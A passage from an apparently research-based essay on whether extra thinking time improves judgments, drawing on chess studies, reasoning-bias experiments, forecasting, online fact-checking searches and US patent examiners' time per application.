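The first move a player mentions is an imperfect measure of her first answer. She may name it only because she wants to examine it, which would exaggerate how much she improves afterwards. But Chassy and colleagues point out that players usually spend time familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose a move. In two similar studies, this took 2.3 and 3.1 minutes on average. If Moxley's players did the same, their first moves already reflected considerable thought, and the comparison measures only the benefit of the last two or three minutes.

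Strong players understand a lot about a position before they have time to calculate. Chassy and colleagues showed 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, and asked which side was better and by how much. Skill accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors. Everyone judged complex positions less accurately than simple ones. According to Gobet, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. As with the residents and emergency physicians, a large gap in knowledge mattered more than any realistic difference in time.

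### Why the slowest moves are the worst

When players choose how long to think, their slow moves are worse than their quick ones. Regan compared the quality of quick and slow moves from two 2024 tournaments. One was a world championship for senior teams, from which Regan took players rated 2000 to 2200. The other was a world championship for children, whose under-8 players had an average rating of 1596.

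| Time spent on the move | Quality of seniors' moves | Quality of under-8s' moves |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 seconds | 3235 ± 90 | 2860 ± 245 |
| At most 30 seconds | 2860 ± 75 | 2170 ± 125 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 1460 ± 85 | 650 ± 235 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | 1235 ± 170 | 465 ± 565 |
| 15 minutes or more | 1410 ± 205 | 700 ± 505 |

The quick moves were better because of the selection problem. Players answer at once when the move is obvious, such as recapturing a piece, and they think for ten minutes when they can't see what to do. Having to hurry lowers the quality of play. Blitz players have to move within ten seconds, and they play hundreds of points worse. With three minutes or less remaining, the seniors played at about 1540, compared with 2175 overall, though the margin of error for the lower figure is 280 points.

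In Sunde and colleagues' 2022 data, the pattern was the same among professionals, whose chance of playing the best move was 1.6 to 2.3 points lower for each extra minute of thought. All the players were rated at least 2500, and the analysis left out their first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory. More time left on the clock, by contrast, went with a higher chance of the best move. Among moves that took equally long and were equally difficult for the engine, the chance was 0.06 points higher for each extra minute left, or nearly 4 points higher for an extra hour. Sunde and colleagues suggest that players with more time left may feel less stress.

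When the analysis held the time spent on a move fixed, players with more time left chose the best move more often. Without that adjustment, they chose it less often. They also spent longer on each move, so the unadjusted comparison mixes the benefit of having more time left with the difficulty of the positions that made them think longer.

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, confirm the main result for in-person professional tournaments. Faster moves were better, even after adjusting for the computation a position required, how clearly the alternatives differed and the player's time pressure. A press release, AlphaGalileo's *Complex decisions*, carries the headline claim "The faster the better" and quotes Sunde as saying that, when measurable difficulty is held constant, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions".

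That statement correctly describes which moves turn out badly, but it does not follow that players should think less. The adjustments account only for how hard a position is for an engine, and Sunde says in the same press release that people who think for longer may find the problem harder. The 2026 paper also reports that time pressure was associated with both faster and worse moves, which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

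For some common endgames, Anderson and colleagues had enough games to compare players who faced an identical position. The players who took longer still blundered more often. This may be because some players had learned the correct move years ago while others had to work it out.

### The value of one more second

To measure the effect of thinking longer, researchers need something that changes how long players think without changing how hard their positions are. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, uses the game's time limit. Many people on the chess site Lichess play both three-minute and five-minute games, and they spend longer per move in the five-minute games simply because they have more time.

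Howard compared each player's moves in five-minute games with the same player's moves at the same turn in three-minute games. Comparing the overall averages would mislead, because different people favour the two kinds of game. The average player in five-minute games had a lower rating (1563, against 1758 in three-minute games) and lost slightly more per move (0.96 pawns, against 0.92). With five minutes, the same players took 1.7 seconds longer per move and their moves were about 0.05 pawns better, which is about 0.03 pawns per extra second.

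An ordinary analysis of the same games gives the opposite result. Each extra second of thought was associated with a move 0.04 pawns worse within three-minute games and 0.02 pawns worse within five-minute games.

Howard's method assumes that the time limit affects a player's moves only by changing how long that player thinks. That may not be quite true, since opponents also have longer in a five-minute game and may create harder problems. If so, a second of thinking is worth more than 0.03 pawns.

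Howard also estimated how much thinking time affects expected score by comparing pairs of moves that the same player made in games with different time limits. The last column of the table gives the results as the effect of doubling the time on the clock. Each range covers two ways of matching the moves.

| Games compared | Extra thinking per move | Gain in expected score per extra second | Gain per move for each doubling of the clock |
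|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 30 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 1.4 to 2.8 points | 0.4 to 0.8 points |
| 30 seconds and 1 minute | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 to 1.1 points | 0.2 to 0.5 points |
| 1 and 3 minutes | 2.1 seconds | 0.14 to 0.27 points | 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| 3 and 5 minutes | 1.7 seconds | 0.04 to 0.06 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 and 10 minutes | 3.5 seconds | 0.05 to 0.07 points | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
| 10 and 15 minutes | 2.4 seconds | 0.05 to 0.07 points | 0.2 to 0.3 points |

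A second of thought is worth at least 25 times as much in the fastest games as in the slowest. But from one-minute games upwards, doubling the time on the clock is worth roughly the same, with no steady decline. The rows compare different groups of players, so small differences between them mean little. The overall pattern matches Regan's ratings, where the value of a second also fell quickly while the value of a doubling fell slowly.

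### Difficulty, skill and the clock

The difficulty of a position can matter more than either the player's skill or the time available. Anderson and colleagues studied 24.6 million decisions by amateurs online and 880,000 by top tournament players, all in endgames with at most six pieces. Computers have solved these endgames completely, so the researchers could identify blunders without relying on an engine's estimate. They defined a blunder as any move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

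They measured danger by the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, β. Someone who moved at random would blunder at a rate of β. Real players do much better, roughly as if they were c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. Their blunder rate is then

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best-fitting value of c is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. When 90% are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%. A top player therefore blunders more often when 90% of the legal moves are blunders than an amateur does when half are.

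Among the amateurs, raising β by 0.2 increased blunders more than a 600-point drop in rating did. In three-minute games, players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less than players who had over a minute left but faced a β 0.2 higher. If the same holds for other kinds of evaluation, breaking a hard item into easier questions could reduce errors more than a longer time limit.

The blunder rate rose sharply as the last seconds ran out but was almost flat when players had more than about 10 seconds left. These times are what remained for the rest of the game, and a player with a minute left may still spend only two seconds on her move, so the result doesn't show that thinking beyond 10 seconds is useless. Extra time on the clock reduced blunders proportionally more for stronger players, and less in positions where most moves were blunders.

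In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues found no strategic reason for this, since the players had a forced win and failed to convert it. Perhaps a rule that usually works misleads experienced players in these positions. In that case, more time would help only if they used it to question the rule.

### Whether players think where it pays

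A player with a fixed amount of time has to decide how long to think about each move. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this, using more than 12 million online games. For each position, they had Stockfish choose one move after a shallow search (depth 1) and another after a deep search (depth 15). The improvement from the shallow choice to the deep one measures how much there is to gain by thinking, and it is zero if both searches choose the same move.

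Players spent longer on positions where the deep search helped more. This relationship was stronger among better players and when the researchers considered only what a player could know before starting to think. Although an engine doesn't model a human mind, over millions of games the measure only needs to separate positions that reward calculation from those that don't. The result also helps explain why slow moves look bad. Players spend more time on positions where a first impression is likely to be wrong, and they don't always find the right move.

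Howard also tested whether players spend the right amount of time on each move. He compared the benefit of an extra second on the current move with the loss from having one second less for the rest of the game. The two are equal when time is divided in the best way. For strong players, Howard could not detect a difference. Weak players in fast games thought for too long. The imbalance was largest in the 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games, where Howard roughly estimates that players spent 40% too long on each move on average. The loss also exceeded the benefit when players were running out of time.

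Lichess sounds a beep and changes the colour of the clock when a player's time is running low. After the warning, players moved faster and made larger mistakes, and weaker players reacted most. Howard counts this as an improvement because the players had been thinking for too long, and the time they saved was worth more later in the game. Howard compares them to a teacher grading a large pile of papers in a limited time. But a teacher gets less help learning the right pace, because she can't tell from a clock or a final result which papers she should have read more slowly.

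## Reasoning and prediction tasks where effort raises confidence more than accuracy

In many reasoning problems, unlike in chess positions, people find little new by thinking longer. A student who doesn't know how to combine two probabilities won't learn how by spending another minute on the question, and one who has settled on a plausible wrong answer may spend that minute defending it. In experiments on such problems, people who worked longer were only slightly more accurate, if at all. Forecasters who received more facts stayed about as accurate but became much more confident.

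### Paying people to think harder

In the best known of these problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's explanation that people find mental effort mildly unpleasant and avoid it when they can. If this fully explains the error, a large enough reward should prevent it.

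In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered 1,236 university students in Nairobi a bonus for a right answer, randomly set at either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

Some students got the bat-and-ball problem and a similar trick question. Others got a base-rate problem, such as estimating the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive test. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, but so do 95 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has about an 8% chance of cancer (8 in 103). Most people give a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is. One version of the problem gave percentages, and the other gave counts and a diagram.

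A third group had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. If the rule is that every card with an even number is green on the other side, and the cards show 3, 8, green and brown, the right choices are the 8 and the brown card. Many people choose the green card instead of the brown one. In a more familiar version with the same logic, students had to decide which customers in a bar to check for under-age drinking.

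| Task | Time with the small bonus | Extra time with the large bonus | Right with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar question | 157 seconds | 56 seconds | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Base rates as percentages | 303 seconds | 142 seconds | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Base rates as counts, with a diagram | 369 seconds | 191 seconds | 25% | +7.5 points |
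| Abstract card problem | 175 seconds | 52 seconds | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Card problem set in a bar | 106 seconds | 29 seconds | 59% | +2.8 points |

Only the gain in the top row is statistically significant. The results rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the percentage version and the abstract card problem, but a gain of up to 18 points on the version with counts remains possible. In another task, students estimated quantities after comparing them with an arbitrary number taken from their year of birth. The large bonus made them spend 24 seconds longer, but the number influenced their estimates just as strongly. Experimental economists had predicted that the large bonus would improve performance by about 25%.

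The experimenters assigned the bonus at random, so its effects give a rough estimate of how much an extra minute of thought improves accuracy. Across the five tasks in the table, the large bonus increased time spent by about 87 seconds and accuracy by 3.7 points. That is 2.5 points per extra minute, though the true figure could be zero. For the bat-and-ball pair alone, the estimate was 11 points per minute. These estimates assume that the bonus affected accuracy only by making people spend more time, but a bonus of a month's income may also make people concentrate harder or make them nervous. Enke and colleagues also compared students who chose to take more or less time, and found that each extra minute was associated with only about 1 more point of accuracy.

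The large bonus hardly changed the students' confidence, so extra effort did not make people surer in this experiment. Their confidence was already high, averaging 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for the card problems, although only 14% of answers to the abstract version were right.

Enke and colleagues conclude that the students mostly lacked "the right way of looking at the problem" rather than the will to work on it. Missing knowledge of this kind fits the base-rate and abstract card problems well. The bat-and-ball problem is different because anyone who can add can check the tempting answer, and that is where the bonus helped. Rewording a problem raised accuracy far more than paying for correct answers did. With the small bonus, students' accuracy was 40 percentage points higher on the bar version of the card problem than on the abstract one, and they took over a minute less.

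### A quick answer, then time to revise it

Psychologists often study how extra time affects answers to such problems with the two-response method, which compares a hurried first answer with an unhurried final one. To keep participants from reasoning before the first answer, experimenters may allow only a few seconds for it and have them remember something else at the same time, such as the pattern of four dots in a grid used in *Adieu Bias*.

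Four experiments with 419 people measured how often people change their minds on base-rate and logic questions. A base-rate question described a group of, for example, 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and asked whether a funny member of the group was more likely to be an accountant or a clown. A logic question asked whether a conclusion followed from two statements, and the conclusion was either valid but unbelievable or invalid but believable.

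| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate questions | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Wrong, then right | 10% | 6% |
| Right, then wrong | 3% | 4% |

Accuracy rose from 33% to 40% on the base-rate questions and from 46% to 48% on the logic questions. On the base-rate questions, people corrected only 15% of their wrong first answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones.

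People scored 33% on the base-rate questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the evidence was misleading them. In the drift-diffusion model, more time makes people less accurate on items like these. Accuracy instead rose a little, perhaps because a few people used the time to consider something new, such as the large number of accountants (995).

Confidence helps explain why there were so few corrections. People were less confident in the answers they went on to change, and they spent longer on them. They were very confident both when their two answers were right and when both were wrong, so they never seriously reconsidered most of their errors. Lower confidence may still be a weak sign of error. In other experiments, which used trick questions whose wording hides a mistake, falling for the trick made people somewhat less confident.

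Even the small gains from revising may overstate the benefit of a second look. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* compared people who gave a hurried first answer and then a final one with a control group who answered once in the ordinary way. The final answers contained fewer errors than the hurried ones but no fewer than the control group's, so the second look seems mainly to have undone the harm from hurrying. In a modified version of the method, the final answers contained more errors than the control group's.

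### Whether right answers come quickly

In the four experiments, people who ended up right had been right from the start in 75% of cases on base-rate questions and 88% on logic questions. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys uses the idea that intuition can produce logical answers to challenge the traditional view that people reason well by overruling their intuitions. *The smart intuitor* reports that cognitive ability correlated more strongly with getting the first answer right (0.44) than with correcting a wrong one (0.22).

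If people reach right answers quickly, a tight time limit should reduce accuracy only a little. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) supports this, reporting that time pressure and a memory task only slightly reduced analytical answers. But Andrew Meyer, who has studied the bat-and-ball problem with Shane Frederick, says in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* that time pressure greatly reduces the share of people who solve it, while encouraging people to take extra time has little effect. He also suspects that many apparently intuitive solutions come from people who have just worked through several versions of the same problem.

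In *Do we de-bias ourselves*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) report data that support Meyer's suspicion. They gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem and asked for a hurried first answer and an unhurried final answer to each. Only 5 people gave correct hurried answers from the start, and some of them may have known the problem already, since 26 of the 62 said they had seen it before. Most of the others who solved it needed time to work out the answer once or twice, and after that their hurried answers were right too.

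Both sides may therefore be right about the problems they studied. People can see at once that a group is nearly all accountants, but someone new to the bat-and-ball problem has to work out the answer.

### Holding on to a wrong answer

Repetition without feedback did not help most of Raoelison and De Neys's participants. For 38 of the 62, both answers were mostly wrong from the first problem to the fiftieth. Boredom can't explain this, because the same people were right 99% of the time on control problems in which the tempting answer was correct. Ten others started out wrong but saw the solution before the twentieth problem.

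Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, studied 14,053 online workers who took a short test containing the bat-and-ball problem up to 25 times. Scores rose by an average of 0.024 correct answers with each repeat. All of this gain came from the minority who kept spending time on the questions.

Telling people that they are wrong often fails to correct them. Meyer and Frederick (2023) tested many kinds of hint on the bat-and-ball problem, in 59 studies with more than 70,000 people. According to Byrd's summary in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, some people found the right answer after a hint, but nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents even after the researchers told them directly that it was wrong. In another experiment, the researchers gave people the correct answer, and many still kept their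 own.

Another experiment, which Meyer describes in the CUHK article, suggests why checking fails. Some participants were told that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and hardly any of them thought the prices differed by $100. Others had to work out the two prices from a version of the problem, and most of them answered $100 and $10. When the researchers asked whether those prices differed by $100, three-quarters tried to justify the claim that they did.

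Missing knowledge can't be the cause here, since everyone involved could subtract 10 from 100. The tempting answer misleads people and also interferes with the check that should expose it. Giving the same person more time is therefore a poor remedy. Someone who checks the finished answer without having tried the problem may do much better.

### More facts and the same accuracy

Evaluators often spend extra time gathering more information. Oskamp (1965) gave 32 judges the true life story of a young man in four instalments. Eight of the judges were practising clinical psychologists, and the rest were psychology students. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, each with five options, and said how sure they were.

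| Instalment just read | Right answers | Average confidence | Answers changed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 26.0% | 33.2% | – |
| Childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| School and college | 28.4% | 46.0% | 11.4 |
| Army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% | 8.1 |

The judges did little better than guessing (20%) at any stage, but their overconfidence grew from 7 points to 25. The psychologists were no more accurate than the students. Baranski and Petrusic report that people are overconfident when judgments are difficult and underconfident when they are easy, both on general-knowledge questions and in visual comparisons. Overconfidence is therefore not surprising on questions this hard, but difficulty doesn't explain why it grew, because the questions did not get harder from one instalment to the next.

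The most likely cause is that nobody can reliably predict a man's answers on a questionnaire from his childhood, and the extra chapters added detail without providing a way to do so. Some of the rise in confidence may also have come from answering the same questions four times. Oskamp couldn't rule this out because the study had no group that answered again without new material.

Paul Slovic ran a similar experiment with eight horse-race handicappers, who assess horses' chances professionally or as serious bettors. They chose the facts they most wanted from a list of 88, and predicted the results of past races with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts. With 5 facts, they picked the winner about 17% of the time and were about 19% confident, so they were well calibrated. With 40 facts, they were no more accurate, but their confidence had risen to about 34%. They probably learned little from the later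 facts because they had asked for the most useful ones first.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) gave knowledgeable fans of American college football up to 30 facts about each game, six at a time, without the teams' names. Accuracy barely improved after the first six facts, but average confidence rose from about 69% to almost 80%.

Overlapping information can produce this result. Suppose that any one fact predicts the winner correctly 60% of the time, and that the errors of any two facts have a correlation of 0.5, because a team that scores a lot also tends to gain a lot of yards. Then n facts carry only as much information as n / (1 + 0.5(n − 1)) independent ones. Six facts are equivalent to 1.7 independent facts and thirty to 1.9, so going from six to thirty raises accuracy from 63% to 64%. A fan who treated the facts as independent would expect it to rise from 73% to 92%. The evaluator in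 the drift-diffusion example who ignored misleading evidence made a similar mistake.

But overlap was only part of the football fans' problem. A statistical model that used the same facts became more accurate as it got more of them, so the later facts contained useful information. The fans couldn't combine that many facts in their heads, and Tsai and colleagues argue that people don't account for this limit when they judge how confident to be.

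Additional information can also make people less accurate. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games from the teams' records and the half-time scores. Half of them also learned the teams' names. Basketball fans who knew the names were more confident but less often right, partly because they picked familiar teams even when the other team was more likely to win. When they bet real money, they earned less, and they still believed the names had helped. The names drew their attention away from better evidence they already had.

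### Searching online for the truth

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on whether searching online helps people judge news articles. The right answer for each article was the most common rating among six professional fact-checkers. Two of the experiments compared separate groups, one of which was told to search. In the other three, people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again.

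| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| New articles, separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| New articles, before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (may be chance) |
| The same articles 3 to 6 months later, before and after | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| New articles on COVID-19, before and after | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (may be chance) |
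| New articles, separate groups, search required | +10.7 points | +15 points |

Searching made people more likely to believe both true and false articles, but did not clearly improve their ability to tell them apart. Someone checking for false articles would therefore miss more of them and wrongly flag fewer true ones. Whether searching helps overall depends on the share of articles that are true. Since most news that people read online is true, searching may still lead to more right verdicts than wrong ones.

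Searching misled many people who were right at first. In the before-and-after experiment on new articles, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed theirs to false. Being asked to rate an article again could alone cause some switching, but the experiments with separate groups found the same overall effect.

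The quality of the search results seems to matter a great deal. In the last experiment, a browser add-on recorded what Google showed each person. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. When at least a tenth of the results came from unreliable sites, people were more likely to believe the false article than people who had not searched. When all the results came from very reliable sites, searching neither raised nor lowered belief in the false article.

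People's search terms partly determined what they saw. About 9% of searches used the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that put "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned none. Reliable outlets seldom use the phrase, so a search for it mostly finds pages that agree with the article. Aslett and colleagues call this lack of reliable results a data void. An evaluator who checks an AI answer by searching for its exact wording could also find mostly pages that agree with it.

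These comparisons do not prove that bad results caused the false beliefs, because people with weaker digital skills were more likely to search for the headline and may be easier to mislead anyway. But the explanation is plausible. Bad results can be misleading, and they can also overlap. Low-quality sites often reuse each other's stories, so five links that seem to confirm a claim may all go back to one report.

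### The claim that thinking harms complex choices

Some psychologists have argued that conscious thought makes certain choices worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked students to rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts', compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. They argued that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their opinions to match. However, taste in jam has no right answer in the way that a diagnosis does, so agreeing less with experts is not clearly an error.

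Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006) concluded that people should leave complex choices to unconscious thought. They described 12 features of each of four cars to students, then either gave the students four minutes to think or kept them busy with word puzzles. About 60% of the distracted students chose the best car. Only about a quarter of those given time to think did, which is no better than guessing.

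The claimed advantage of distraction has not held up well. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 399 people, far more than in earlier studies, and found no advantage. They also pooled the published studies and concluded that the positive results came mainly from small samples. Payne and colleagues (2008) had already pointed out that the original experiment forced people to think for a fixed time. People who could stop when they were ready did at least as well as distracted people.

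The students also had to think from memory because they could no longer see the descriptions of the cars. After a minute or so, they may have remembered little of the list. This makes them a poor model of evaluators who can reread the material. Most people would not have expected the result. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025), people rated deliberation as better than intuition for complex reasoning. A manager who shares this view may trust slow verdicts too much, since deliberation adds so little on many of the problems above.

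### What did make people more accurate

Teaching people the right method helps when they lack it. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) briefly explained the logic behind the base-rate question and the conjunction problem, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Accuracy rose after the training, including in the hurried first answers. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues got similar results with 147 French speakers in a study that added the bat-and-ball problem. Such training covers only the mistakes the trainer already knows about, but it does not require evaluators to spend longer on each item afterwards.

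Training also helps with real forecasts. In a four-year forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies, Chang and colleagues (2016) compared people who had received less than an hour of training with people who had received none. The training covered habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The trained forecasters' error scores were 6 to 11% lower each year.

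Considering the opposite can help people who already have the knowledge they need. When people answering general-knowledge questions wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong, their confidence became more realistic. Writing down a reason in its favour had no such effect. Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) mentioned an arbitrary price to car experts before asking them to value a used car, and the price pulled their valuations towards it. Asking the experts for arguments against that price cut its influence by more than half. By contrast, the students in Enke and colleagues' study resisted such numbers no better when a month's income was at stake.

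The method also works for numerical estimates. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had people estimate the dates of historical events, then assume that they were wrong, think about why, and estimate again. The average of a person's two estimates was about 4% closer to the truth than the first estimate alone. The gain was less than 1% for people who estimated again without these instructions. Averaging one person's estimate with someone else's improved accuracy more than averaging two estimates from the same person, with or without the instructions.

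## Patent examiners and code reviewers with fewer hours per item

Patent offices and software companies pay people to judge other people's work, and some have cut the time per item without changing the task. These evaluators do the job for years and may spend days on one item, unlike the students and volunteers in most experiments. When they have less time, they mostly approve more, because in both jobs approving takes less work than objecting.

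### Applications that pass unless someone objects

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, normally for 20 years from the date of the application. The US Patent Office receives 300,000 to 500,000 applications a year, and the law presumes that each one meets the requirements. An examiner has to give a written reason to refuse an application. If she can't find one, she has to grant the patent.

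The most common objections are that the invention is obvious (raised against 72% of applications) and that it isn't new (56%). To show that an invention isn't new, an examiner needs one earlier document that describes all of it. Showing that an invention is obvious takes longer. For a mug with a built-in thermometer, the examiner might find one document about mugs and another about thermometers in kettles, then argue that any competent designer would have combined them.

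Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions, writing objections and answering the applicant's arguments. Granting a patent ends this work, but a refused applicant can ask to continue the examination. Examiners with less time should therefore approve more applications. An examiner who stops searching early will also miss some earlier inventions, as the search law predicts for hidden faults of any kind, and so have fewer reasons to refuse.

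### Promotions that cut the hours

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) tested this prediction using promotions. The Patent Office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion cuts their hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. The study followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications. The table gives the hours for applications about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the share of applications that examiners granted. The last column also adjusts for years of experience.

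| Examiner's grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after adjusting for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |
| GS-13, with some power to sign off alone | 25.3 | 16.1 points | 7.7 points |
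| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 points | 10.8 points |

Grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the version of the analysis, as examiners' hours per application roughly halved. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7 examiner, the overall grant rate of 68% would fall by about 14 percentage points, and the patent office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

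The office sets these hours, so the examiners' own choice of pace doesn't distort the comparison. Examiners also don't choose their cases, because supervisors assign applications within a technical field roughly at random. Frakes and Wasserman checked this using the share of applications from large organisations, which examiners can't influence, and found that it hardly changed from GS-11 upwards.

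Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself at earlier grades, because lenient examiners might be more likely to win promotion or stay in the job, which would skew a comparison between different examiners. In 2012, Lemley and Sampat had compared different examiners and found that those with longer service granted more patents. Frakes and Wasserman got the same result when they compared different people, but when they followed individuals and adjusted for grade, grant rates rose in the first few years of service and later fell back.

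Examiners are also promoted at different points in their careers, which helps separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. Their grant rates jumped when they reached GS-14 and then declined. After more than eight years at that grade, their grant rates were about 7 percentage points lower than when they arrived. If experience made examiners more lenient, their grant rates should have kept rising between promotions.

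The effect of less time is harder to separate from the effect of less oversight, because the last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more decisions alone. Those two promotions account for more than half of the 10.8-point rise in the last column. But the largest and most consistent fall was in obviousness objections, which take the most time, and Frakes and Wasserman argue that examiners who had simply become careless would cut back on every kind of objection. The grant rate had also begun to rise at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in oversight.

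Frakes and Wasserman used renewals to test whether the additional patents were weaker, since owners have to pay to keep a patent in force. After eight years, owners were 42 percentage points less likely to renew patents from GS-14 examiners than patents from GS-7 examiners. The additional patents can't account for the whole difference. If the grant rate rose from 54% to 73%, they make up about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14, so even if owners renewed none of them, the renewal rate could fall by only about 26 points. Renewal also measures whether a patent is worth money to its owner, and an invalid patent can be worth a lot.

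### A second opinion on drug patents

A better test of an examiner's decision is whether other examiners with more time reach the same one. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) compared American decisions on drug patents with those of the European Patent Office, which has similar legal standards but whose examiners work in teams and have more time per application. Companies had sought European protection for over 86% of the drug patents in the sample.

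Drug companies usually patent the active ingredient first. Later they apply for secondary patents on features such as the dose or how patients take the drug, which can delay cheaper copies. An active ingredient has a chemical structure that an examiner can look up, and the rules for judging it are fairly clear. It is harder to decide whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious. The European Patent Office accepted 93% of the active-ingredient patents that American examiners had granted, and 84% of the secondary ones.

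American examiners get nearly 25 hours per drug application at pay grade GS-11 and less than 18 at GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman compared patents that examiners granted in the year before and the year after a promotion. After promotion, the share that the European office also accepted fell by 9.7 percentage points for secondary patents and by 2.3 points for active-ingredient patents. The smaller drop could be chance. It was based on only 162 patents, and the European office accepted 96% of them, so there was little disagreement to explain.

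Agreement gradually returned to its earlier level within a year of the promotion. This helps explain why agreement was only about 10 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-11, even though each of the three promotions was followed by a drop of about 10 points. Examiners may learn to work within the shorter time. Frakes and Wasserman therefore suggest phasing in each cut over a year instead of imposing it within two weeks.

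The drop and recovery could also occur because examiners take extra care before a promotion and relax for a while after it. A reform in February 2010 helps to rule this out as the only explanation, because it gave every examiner two more hours per application, regardless of grade. The quality of secondary patents, as measured by European agreement, then improved, while that of active-ingredient patents did not change. The drop after promotion also seems to have been smaller when the European office had acted first and the American examiner could read its search report.

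The extra hours must have helped examiners tell good applications from bad ones. If they had refused applications at random, the European office would have been no more likely to accept the patents they granted. More time might also have made examiners object to sound applications, but the comparison covers only granted patents, so it doesn't show how many good applications they refused.

### What extra hours would cost and save

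Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for secondary drug patents would cost roughly $20 million a year, or about $850 for each of about 23,400 applications. They predict 35% fewer lawsuits over these patents, which would save $32.2 million. The saving could be anywhere from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so it might not cover the cost.

The effects on drug prices are much larger and harder to judge. Cheaper copies would arrive an average of 52 days earlier, and buyers would gain about $3.9 billion. Most of that would come out of drug companies' revenue. The gain from more people getting the drugs is only about $90 million. Lower revenue could also discourage research, and the studies that Frakes and Wasserman cite imply a loss of 0.15 to 1.1 new drugs a year. At the upper figure, the reform would do more harm than good if each lost drug would have been worth more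 than $3.5 billion to society, a question Frakes and Wasserman leave open.

The estimate also depends on how often someone checks the examiner's decision later. In the study, 39% of the secondary patents went to court. Lawsuits over ordinary patents are rare, and Lemley argued in 2001 that letting the courts examine the few patents that matter is cheaper than examining all of them thoroughly. Even for drugs, courts and settlements would have brought about two-thirds of the cheaper copies to market earlier anyway. Quick first judgments make more sense when a reliable second check exists and most errors do little harm before it.

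### How fast reviewers read code

At many software companies, a second developer reviews each change to a program before it takes effect. Formal inspections, in which reviewers prepare separately and then meet, are uncommon in industry. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) report in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* that developers complain about the time these inspections take.

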